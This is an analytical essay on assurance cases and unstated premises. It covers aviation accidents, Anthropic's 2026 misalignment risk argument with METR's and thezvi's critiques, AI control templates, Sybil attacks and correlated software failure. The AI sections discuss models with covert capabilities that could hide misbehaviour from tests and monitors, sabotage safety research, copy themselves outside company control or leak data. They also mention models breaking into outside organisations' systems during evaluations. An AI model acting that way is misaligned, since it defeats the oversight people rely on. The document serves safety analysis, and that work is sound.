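An assurance case can list its assumptions correctly and still give no reason to believe them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, developed it to make the arguments more rigorous and to have them examined more critically.

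The method allows only a few types of argument step. One splits a claim into parts, another calculates one quantity from others, and another moves from a claim about one thing to the same claim about something equivalent. Each step has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the smaller claims imply the larger one. The side-claim needs its own support.

In the argument for C1, A3 is the side-claim for the calculation, and A4 is the side-claim for the step from the tested reviewers to those in service. In GSN, the team can complete the diagram by writing A3 as an assumption, but under Assurance 2.0 the argument is incomplete until somebody supports A3. A side-claim is also more informative than de Kleer's extra assumption, which was only that a step was sound.

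A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, or the step that leads to it, might be wrong. Anyone who examines the case can add one. For example, a colleague might write that the same supplier hosts two of the three reviewers and may have built both from one model. The team then has to investigate. If the supplier shows that the models are unrelated, the team records that answer next to the defeater for anyone who later has the same doubt. This resolves the doubt but doesn't prove A3, because the same texts may still be hard for unrelated models. If the two reviewers turn out to be the same model, the team has to withdraw C1 and report C2.

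Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that the team has answered every known doubt and searched hard enough to believe that nothing it missed would change the decision. The team can still accept a small remaining risk, but it has to say so and explain why the risk is tolerable.

The method's weak point is the search for doubts, because a team that raises few doubts has few to answer, and its case may look better than a more careful team's. Side-claims also need support from further claims, so the argument must still end in evidence or judgement that people accept. The method makes those end points more obvious.

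GSN now has symbols for challenges too. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists such "dialectic" notation among the areas of change, and gsn2x's documentation includes counter-goals and counter-solutions. Whether anyone has to answer a counter-goal depends on the rules a team or regulator adopts.

Bloomfield and Rushby care so much about unsupported premises because of their experience with aircraft. They distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation, sometimes along with earlier steps such as hazard analysis. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a typical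 but extreme example. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in verified software, where the bugs were at the edges of what the proofs covered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a software function called MCAS acted on a wrong sensor reading. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down whenever the sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

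Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the company's analysis assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the procedure they had memorised.

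On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning it would be rare and might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload. The two more serious classes are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines the safety requirements the design must meet. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft. If Boeing had classified this hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS act on the reading of one sensor. The hazard class, and therefore the design, depended on the assumption about pilots.

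Boeing did test the pilots' response in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots dealt with it. But the engineers didn't simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In flight, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The fault that created the hazard therefore also made it harder for them to respond as Boeing had assumed.

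The report compares the two accident flights with an earlier flight of the Indonesian aircraft, on which a different crew had the same fault.

| Flight | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the previous flight | Countered several movements, then cut the power to the stabiliser motor. Restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but the last few only partly | Crashed. 189 people died |
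| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently cut the power. The nose stayed heavy, and the data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the end | Crashed. 157 people died |

None of the three crews responded as the analysis assumed. The Board based this finding on preliminary accident reports, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the Board was not analysing the accident pilots' actions. But the assumption was about crews in general, so the flight that landed safely was also evidence against it.

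FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly, partly because manufacturers had to show that their controls and warnings would minimise crew mistakes. An entry in an assumption register would have had fields for that condition and for what the simulator tests did not cover. An expiry date would probably have helped less, because Boeing did revisit the hazard assessment when it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. It had pilots evaluate the change in a simulator and kept the same classification.

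After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to make the assumption true by changing the pilots' instructions. In November 2018, four months before the second crash, it issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms of a false reading and telling crews to cut the power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off.

The Board made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany such a failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
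- Manufacturers of all other large passenger and cargo aircraft certified in the United States should do the same.
- The FAA should notify regulators in other countries.
- It should develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.
- It should then make those methods part of certification, and re-examine the assumptions that its guidance already allows.
- It should develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
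- It should then require such systems on these aircraft.

The second recommendation was needed because the same assumptions were in use elsewhere. Boeing told the Board that it relied on them for flight controls on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed other manufacturers to do the same. A register covering all these aircraft would have let people look up the affected assessments. Instead, each manufacturer had to search its own.

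The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor first among the aircraft's safety issues, followed by the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands. The revised software compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. Safety now depends less on the pilots responding quickly. Reducing that dependence is usually better than trying to prove that they will always respond quickly.

### Whether assurance cases improve safety

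The crashes don't show whether an assurance case would have helped, because Boeing followed the FAA's established safety assessment process and didn't use a GSN diagram or an Assurance 2.0 argument. An engineer could have written "pilots will act immediately" in an assumption symbol without examining it further. A colleague assigned to find defeaters might have asked what else would be happening in the cockpit.

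The most direct attempt to collect the evidence is *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, which David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill wrote for NASA in 2017. They surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven main claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out how each might come about, the evidence for and against it, and any caveats. This approach is a good way to find out why people value assurance cases, but it can't establish how many accidents they have prevented. People who have spent years on assurance cases may also be inclined to think well of them.

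Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She thought analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0's defeaters partly answer this objection, although the people who look for them may still want the case to succeed.

The strongest evidence for Leveson's concern is the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan in 2006. Fuel caught fire after the aircraft had refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which was meant to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety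 case depended on this assumption, but nobody had treated it as one that needed checking.

Flawed reasoning isn't limited to the Nimrod safety case. In 2006 William Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined several published safety cases and found fallacies in their arguments, such as conclusions drawn from too little evidence. Writing an argument down doesn't make it sound, but outsiders could find these mistakes only because the arguments were written down.

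Defenders of safety cases can point to the North Sea oil industry. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain to require a safety case for every offshore installation. The industry's record on large oil and gas leaks later improved. But companies also changed their equipment, training and management during those years, and regulators became stricter, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases. Haddon-Cave, too, recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on the risks.

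Accident records are unlikely to show whether assurance cases improve safety, since serious accidents are rare and regulators don't choose at random which industries must write them. It would be easier to test whether linking assumptions to claims helps engineers withdraw the right claims when an assumption fails. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same safety argument, with the links included for only one group, then tell both groups that an assumption had failed and ask which claims to withdraw. This wouldn't measure whether the engineers would have noticed the failure themselves.

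## What published AI safety arguments say about their premises

AI developers also write safety arguments, usually to show that a new model is safe enough to use or release. Much of their evidence comes from evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. If a model fails every test of hacking skill, for example, its developer may conclude that it can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. That conclusion depends on several premises besides the test results, and developers don't always state them.

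### Declaring the assumptions behind an evaluation

Barnett (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a paper with Lisa Thiergart, proposes that regulators make developers identify and justify the key assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the following:

- **Comprehensive threat modelling:** the evaluators have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy task validity:** evaluators usually can't test the harm itself, so they use a safer or simpler task. They assume that a model that fails this task would also fail at the real thing.
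- **Adequate elicitation:** the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. Better instructions, tools or more attempts would not have changed the result much.

Suppose a developer gives a model 40 hacking puzzles, it solves two, and the developer concludes that the model can't help criminals break into a bank. This conclusion could be wrong for any of three reasons that wouldn't show up in the test report. Criminals could use the model to write convincing emails to the bank's staff, which nobody tested. The puzzles could be harder than a typical break-in, or the model could be able to solve 20 of them with better tools.

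Developers also use evaluations to forecast what future models will be able to do, which requires further assumptions. For instance, a developer who plans to stop at an early warning sign assumes that the sign will appear before the danger and leave enough time to act.

Barnett thinks developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Even so, the proposal is that regulation relying on evaluations should halt development if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the developer hasn't adequately justified the assumptions. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, evaluators accept the listed assumptions as true.

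The obvious objection is that the rule might stop most advanced AI development today. Someone who shares Barnett's view of the risks could reply that it should, because the evaluations would otherwise give false comfort. The rule also favours people who declare few assumptions, as Assurance 2.0 does, so a regulator would need its own list to compare with the developer's.

### What company frameworks commit to

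After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, a research group. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

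Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

Under the benchmark behind the scores, a company should set pairs of thresholds. The first is a level of danger, such as how much a model helps a novice with a harmful task. The second is how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that level. The company should also explain why meeting the second threshold keeps the risk below the maximum it will accept, and this explanation contains most of the assumptions.

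For example, a company might promise that if a model becomes dangerous enough, a filter will block 99% of harmful requests. Relying on that filter assumes that attackers won't try very often. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A register entry for the filter would therefore need to state how many attempts the company expects and how it limits them.

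Few companies publish enough information for readers to do this kind of check. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified, so little supports the assumption that their threat modelling is comprehensive.

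Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a log of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company learned something or just lowered its standards.

The scores are partly subjective, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A framework is mainly a set of promises about process, so a reader who wants to know why a company believes a particular model is safe needs an argument about that model.

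### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. The section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, most with numbered sub-claims.

Anthropic defines misalignment broadly. It counts part of a model's processing as misaligned if that processing could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. Anthropic's section on misalignment covers only the kind that could lead to catastrophe, and lists eight pathways to it, including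 a model undermining safety research and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

Anthropic's argument starts by dividing the total expected harm into three parts. The first comes from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, which Anthropic rates as low in Claim 8. The second comes from pathways that aren't on Anthropic's list, which it considers good enough in Claim 7. The third comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through a listed pathway. Anthropic splits this third part by whether it already has reason to think the misalignment exists. It then splits the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances.

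For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the chance that it occurs, times the harm it would do without safeguards, times the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
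| Unknown and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers chance and harm together, as low | Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Several of the other claims depend on it because the argument for them is that Anthropic would have seen a certain kind of misalignment if it existed, and hasn't. Claim 1 is not in the table because it doesn't estimate any of the quantities listed there.

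An argument like this depends on who looked for faults. Suppose the invented team announces that nobody has found a faulty text among those released since launch. If only the three reviewers have looked, the announcement is very little evidence that the texts are sound, because the reviewers had already approved them.

Anthropic has made its argument about sabotage risk more detailed over time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an early version, in which the company argued that the risk from two older models was very low but not negligible. In the sabotage section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first two claims were about prior expectations and the results of an alignment assessment, which tests how a model tends to behave. By August, Anthropic had made both part of Claim 3.

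### What depends on Claim 1

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, goes through Anthropic's report claim by claim and notes that Anthropic itself says many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The next table shows which claims depend on Claim 1. Its last two columns contain an assessment of the argument that is not Anthropic's.

| Claim | Effect of withdrawing Claim 1 | Support that remains |
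|---|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weaker. The known misbehaviour might be the visible part of something worse | Anthropic's study of the misbehaviour it has seen |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Much weaker | Experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and a review of how Anthropic trained the current ones |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Much weaker | A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe |
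| 5. Safeguards will probably limit the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Much weaker, because people have to detect a problem before they can respond | Outside customers are less likely than Anthropic's own staff to give a model dangerous opportunities |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Little is left | Barriers that work without detecting anything, such as limits on a model's access |
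| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Mostly unaffected | The search for pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Somewhat weaker, because a planted flaw could be harder to find | Few people have both the skill and a motive |

Claim 3 shows why the links matter, because its conclusion is stronger than any of its four sub-claims. Each sub-claim gives a reason to doubt that severe pervasive misalignment exists. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". The experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the review of the training process each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from the four together that it is "very unlikely".

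Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a badly misaligned model has a 20% chance of leaving no trace in ordinary use and a 20% chance of passing the alignment assessment. If these are independent, it has a 4% chance of doing both. But if the models that leave no trace are exactly the ones that can hide their behaviour from the assessment, the chance of both is 20%. The invented team had the same problem with its two test reports, which both depended on A4.

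This problem affects the experiments less, because Anthropic trained those models to be misaligned and so knew what to look for. It found that the bad behaviour wasn't subtle, which is also some evidence for Claim 1. It is weaker evidence about misalignment that arises by accident, which might look different.

Claim 5 relies on a chain of four steps for most harm from internal use. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then act. The third step is strong if each attempt carries its own risk of discovery. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, a model that makes 100 attempts would go undetected only 0.6% of the time. But this calculation multiplies probabilities, as the team did for C1, so it requires the same kind of independence. A model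 that knows how to avoid detection could avoid it all 100 times, and the argument relies on Claim 1 to rule out such a model.

thezvi has another doubt about this step. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some milder misbehaviour, so the early signs of something serious might not stand out.

The sharpest disagreement is over Claim 6. thezvi rejects it because pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has, by definition, escaped detection, so safeguards are unlikely to have dealt with it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 possible models have strong covert capabilities. Of those 1,000, 100 have unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards fail against 90 of those 100. Of the other 9,000, 90 have it, and safeguards fail against 27 of those 90.

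Safeguards therefore fail against 90% of the misaligned models in the first group and 30% in the second. Overall, they fail against 117 of the 190 misaligned models, or 62%. Claim 6 has to be about those 190 models. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all models gives 36%, which is too low because the first group contains only a tenth of all models but misalignment is much more common in it. Dividing the risk into factors is valid, but anyone who estimates the last factor has to suppose that the earlier failures have already happened.

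Claim 4 holds up slightly better, because a model that can hide its intentions still has to be good at everything else a catastrophe requires. But a catastrophe would also require secrecy, so withdrawing Claim 1 removes some of the support for Claim 4 too.

Claim 7 doesn't depend much on Claim 1, but it has other problems. It is the same as Barnett's assumption of comprehensive threat modelling. thezvi points out that an explanation of why eight listed dangers are under control is little evidence about a ninth, because the people who designed the defences had those eight in mind. The list would be better evidence if somebody else had drawn it up after the defences were in place. According to thezvi, Claim 5 also cites Claim 7 in its argument about irreversible harm. Somebody should check that Claim 7 doesn't in turn depend on the safeguards that Claim 5 is supposed to establish.

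### The evidence for Claim 1 and the final rating

Much depends on Claim 1, and the evidence for it includes Anthropic's tests of whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave important things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at well-chosen moments. The models did poorly on these tests. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but likely to become less true.

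A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its ability. The tests therefore assume adequate elicitation, which for this ability is close to assuming Claim 1. Evidence from inside a model, such as its internal activity during a test, would help because it depends less on the model's behaviour. Thezvi takes some reassurance from Anthropic's evidence of this type.

Anthropic acknowledges four main limitations. Covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, which raises doubt about Claim 1. Models might recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which would affect the tests behind Claims 1 and 3. For Claim 4, context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Finally, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would affect any claim that relies on experience with earlier models.

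This is a useful list, but admitting a limitation should have some effect on the related claims. thezvi complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection and then reaches the conclusion it would have reached anyway. Linking each limitation to the claims it affects would make this easier for both Anthropic and its critics to spot.

The overall rating also changed without a clear link to a premise. Anthropic reasoned that the claims would make the risk through the eight pathways "very low", but rated it "low". When it released its next models, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic also retroactively changed its rating for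 February from "very low" to "low".

Raising the rating was cautious, but a general increase in uncertainty doesn't show which premise the incidents weakened or what evidence would justify lowering the rating again. The lower rating was hard to defend anyway. As thezvi notes, Claim 8 alone sets the minimum at "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

After reading the report, thezvi accepts several of the eight claims and still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but is slightly less confident because the arguments were weaker than expected.

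### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

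The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

Stelling and colleagues divide safety cases for advanced AI into three types, which help explain the disagreement. An inability argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Anthropic uses all three, so its conclusion seems to have several sources of support, while METR relies mostly on inability arguments.

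An inability argument no longer holds once a company builds a more capable model. Better safeguards can't restore it, because it doesn't depend on safeguards. The company then has to rely on the control and alignment arguments, which METR found weak. If METR is also right that Anthropic's methods might miss a rise in risk, then Anthropic has no dependable indicator of whether the assumption its safety case depends on most still holds.

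METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data for this review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not.

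Anthropic's threshold is numerical, unlike terms such as "unlikely" or "low". Anthropic would cross it if AI's contribution to AI research doubled the pace of progress from before AI helped. METR and Anthropic could still reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would be working now without AI.

Another Anthropic indicator, the CoBench test, is easier to measure. It tests whether models can find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score about 85%. Anyone with access to the test can repeat it. The link between the score and the ability to replace research staff is still an assumption, since a model might diagnose old problems well but choose new ones poorly. Barnett would call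 this a question of proxy task validity.

### Templates for AI safety cases

Several research groups have published outlines for safety arguments that developers could fill in. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues proposed a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers much help with hacking. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, derives substitute tasks from them, and then connects those tasks to test results. This makes two of Barnett's assumptions explicit steps, so a reader can see which part of the argument fails if a substitute task is a bad one.

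In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues published a sketch of a control argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. Testers build models that deliberately try to leak data in an imitation of the real workplace. The safety case depends on three premises: the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer makes cautious predictions from the test results. If any of these is false, the tests don't show that the real system is safe.

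Both outlines attach assumptions to particular steps, which a flat log doesn't do. A developer who adopts one has to add who will monitor each assumption and when the evidence expires, because these depend on the company and the model. Filling in an outline also doesn't make its assumptions true. Mikita Balesni and colleagues, who outlined safety cases for models that might secretly pursue their own goals, concluded in 2024 that developers couldn't yet confidently meet many of the assumptions involved.

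### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification requirement should help with the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found.

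The law doesn't require a company to list the assumptions behind each claim, and may even discourage doing so. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones.

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a register. The Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show that they comply by signing the code. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the company must update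 the report if any of them occurs.

For Anthropic's argument, those conditions would presumably include the discovery of strong covert capabilities. But the code requires conditions under which the justification as a whole would fail, so a company could comply with one list for an entire model, without recording that one condition removes Claim 6 while another affects only Claim 8. The full reports also go to the AI Office, so independent researchers may never see the conditions.

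### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Knowing what a safety claim depends on is of limited use if nobody can tell whether the claim is true. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complained in September that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, added that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

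Anthropic had published eight numbered claims a month earlier. The numbering lets critics say exactly where they disagree, as thezvi and METR did. But nobody outside the company can say what observation would turn "somewhat likely" into "unlikely", and thezvi doesn't think "low" risk has a strict definition. Claim 1 would be easier to check if Anthropic stated in advance which score on which test of covert reasoning would make it withdraw the claim.

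Cotra doubts that tidier claims are the main thing missing, because the science is too young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time verifying companies' safety cases and more time producing evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible.

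Public evidence would let rival companies copy methods that work, which is difficult now because they can't easily share details in private. It would also let independent scientists, who gain less from fast development, help set standards, and let readers judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. For example, METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face explained its methods in an appendix but left out the instructions METR had given its AI tools.

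If a company can't support a premise, Barnett would have the regulator halt development. Cotra thinks companies should slow down when they need to, but that shared standards have to wait until people agree on how large the risk is and how well current safeguards work. Under either approach, someone has to record the unsupported premise. For Claim 1, the most useful entry in the evidence field might be a list of experiments that nobody has done.

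## Testing whether participants are independent

C1, hybrid key exchange and Anthropic's argument that monitoring would catch repeated misbehaviour all rely on separate safeguards not failing together. This requires independence, meaning that one participant's failure or corruption doesn't make another's more likely. Testing participants one at a time can't confirm this. If one of three reviewers misses 5% of faulty texts, its test result is the same whether or not the other two miss the same texts.

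Independence can fail because one party controls several participants, or because participants with nothing obvious in common make the same mistakes.

### Thresholds and false identities

Many security systems tolerate a limited number of corrupt participants. In a threshold scheme, for example, nine members might each hold a key, with any five needed to sign or decrypt something. A thief who steals four keys cannot sign or decrypt anything with them.

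Servers that have to agree on a shared record need a similar limit on how many of them can be corrupt. Suppose up to f of n servers may be corrupt, and corrupt servers may send different votes to different servers. The honest servers can't wait for every vote, because the corrupt ones may never reply, so they accept a record once n − f servers have voted for it. Any two groups of n − f servers share at least n − 2f members. If n is greater than 3f, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest server never votes for two conflicting records, so they can't both be accepted. Ten servers can therefore tolerate three corrupt ones, since any two groups of seven share at least four members.

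Both rules count participants, but their guarantees depend on how many separate parties control those participants. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* describes how one attacker can pose as many participants. If one person secretly runs four of the ten servers, those four could be the only servers shared by two groups of seven, and each group could accept a different record.

One defence is to make every participant solve a puzzle that takes computing effort. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the slowest honest participant can solve 1,000 puzzles in the same time and pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass any number of them. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this either, because false identities can vouch for one another. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify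 identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. If a system uses such an authority, the register needs an entry for it.

The invented team has the same weakness on a small scale. Releasing a text takes two approvals, and an outside supplier hosts two of the three reviewers. The supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could get any text approved, whatever the third reviewer decides.

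### Three cryptocurrency thefts

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. Fortune (2022) reported that five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that hold signing keys, had to approve each withdrawal. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine, and the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, held the key to a fifth. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, Sky Mavis asked the DAO in November 2021 to help it cope with a surge of users, and the DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

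In March 2022 an attacker broke into Sky Mavis's systems, took control of its four validators and used one of its servers to obtain the DAO's signature. Ronin's *Back to Building*, an account of what went wrong, puts the loss at 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The total was worth about $600 million. Because Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, the theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't take money out.

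Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing any one of the nine keys. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least five keys is about 0.09%. If breaking into one company gives access to five keys, and the chance of that break-in is 10%, the thief's chance rises to at least 10%. In this example, shared control makes the theft of five keys more than 100 times as likely.

Sky Mavis said it would raise the threshold to eight of nine and add more validators. A thief with the same five keys would then need three more, but withdrawals would stop whenever two of the nine validators were offline. Adding validators only helps if different people run them.

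Multichain, another bridge, collapsed in July 2023 after more than $125 million left it without explanation. It had split its signing keys among several servers so that no single server could move the money. A week later, its team said that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May, and that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. The team couldn't get into them. Splitting the keys protected users against the theft of one server but not against whoever controlled the account.

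In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet at the exchange Bybit without stealing the signers' keys, even though several people had to approve each transfer. The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software, and altered the web page that the signers used. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction the signers approved handed over control of the wallet. A list of who held which key would not have revealed the signers' shared weakness, which was that they all trusted the same page.

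### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Participants can fail together even if nobody controls more than one of them. In the 1970s, software engineers began trying to have separate teams write the same program from one specification, then run all the versions and take the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a system built from three mediocre programs could be very reliable.

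In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average was about 700 failures. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

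Supporters of the method objected that the students hadn't followed all its rules and more careful development would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not concluded that multiple versions were useless.

Their data support both halves of that reply. If three of the 27 programs are picked at random and vote, at least two of them fail on about 37 inputs per million on average, which is 19 times lower than the average failure rate of a single program. If the programs failed independently, the rate would be about one per million, or more than 600 times lower than a single program's. Someone deciding whether to pay for three versions might be happy with a factor of 19, but multiplying the failure rates in a safety argument would understate the risk more than thirtyfold. The experiment used student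 programmers and only one problem, so neither factor carries over to other systems.

### The Eckhardt–Lee formula

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programmers who never meet tend to fail on the hard ones. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

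P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

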